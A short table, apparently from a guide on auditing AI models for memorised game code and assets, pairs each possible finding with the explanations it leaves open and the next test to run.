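Most findings leave more than one explanation open, and the next test should be the one that best separates them.

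| Finding | Explanations still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Published items match much more often than controls | Training on the studio's release, a fork or a decompilation; poorly matched controls | Look for errors or names unique to one copy; repeat with new controls |
| Both groups match at similar rates | Boilerplate or engine code; leaked controls; too few items to detect a difference | Inspect the matches; use more distinctive items and a larger sample |
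| Neither group matches | No training on the game; training without memorisation; memorised text that rarely comes out | Use longer prompts and more draws; with open weights, read the probabilities |
| The service refuses most reference requests | A copyright filter; a general policy; random refusals | Report no result; ask the provider for its own test results |
| One long, distinctive match but no difference in rates | Memorisation of a famous fragment; a passage copied from elsewhere | Search for other copies; test the neighbouring functions |
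| The behaviour matches but the text doesn't | Learned code; a wiki's description; an obvious solution | Test undocumented quirks; compare with a reference model |
| An agent rebuilds the game with low text similarity | Independent work; a rewrite of code it could read | Read the session record; repeat offline without the files |
| A generated texture looks familiar but scores no higher than the controls | A shared style; a partial copy that the detector missed | Compare smaller sections and shifted versions with the game's file |
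| A match doesn't recur a month later | A new model version or filter; a low-probability output | Rerun the dated version with all the controls, if it is still available |
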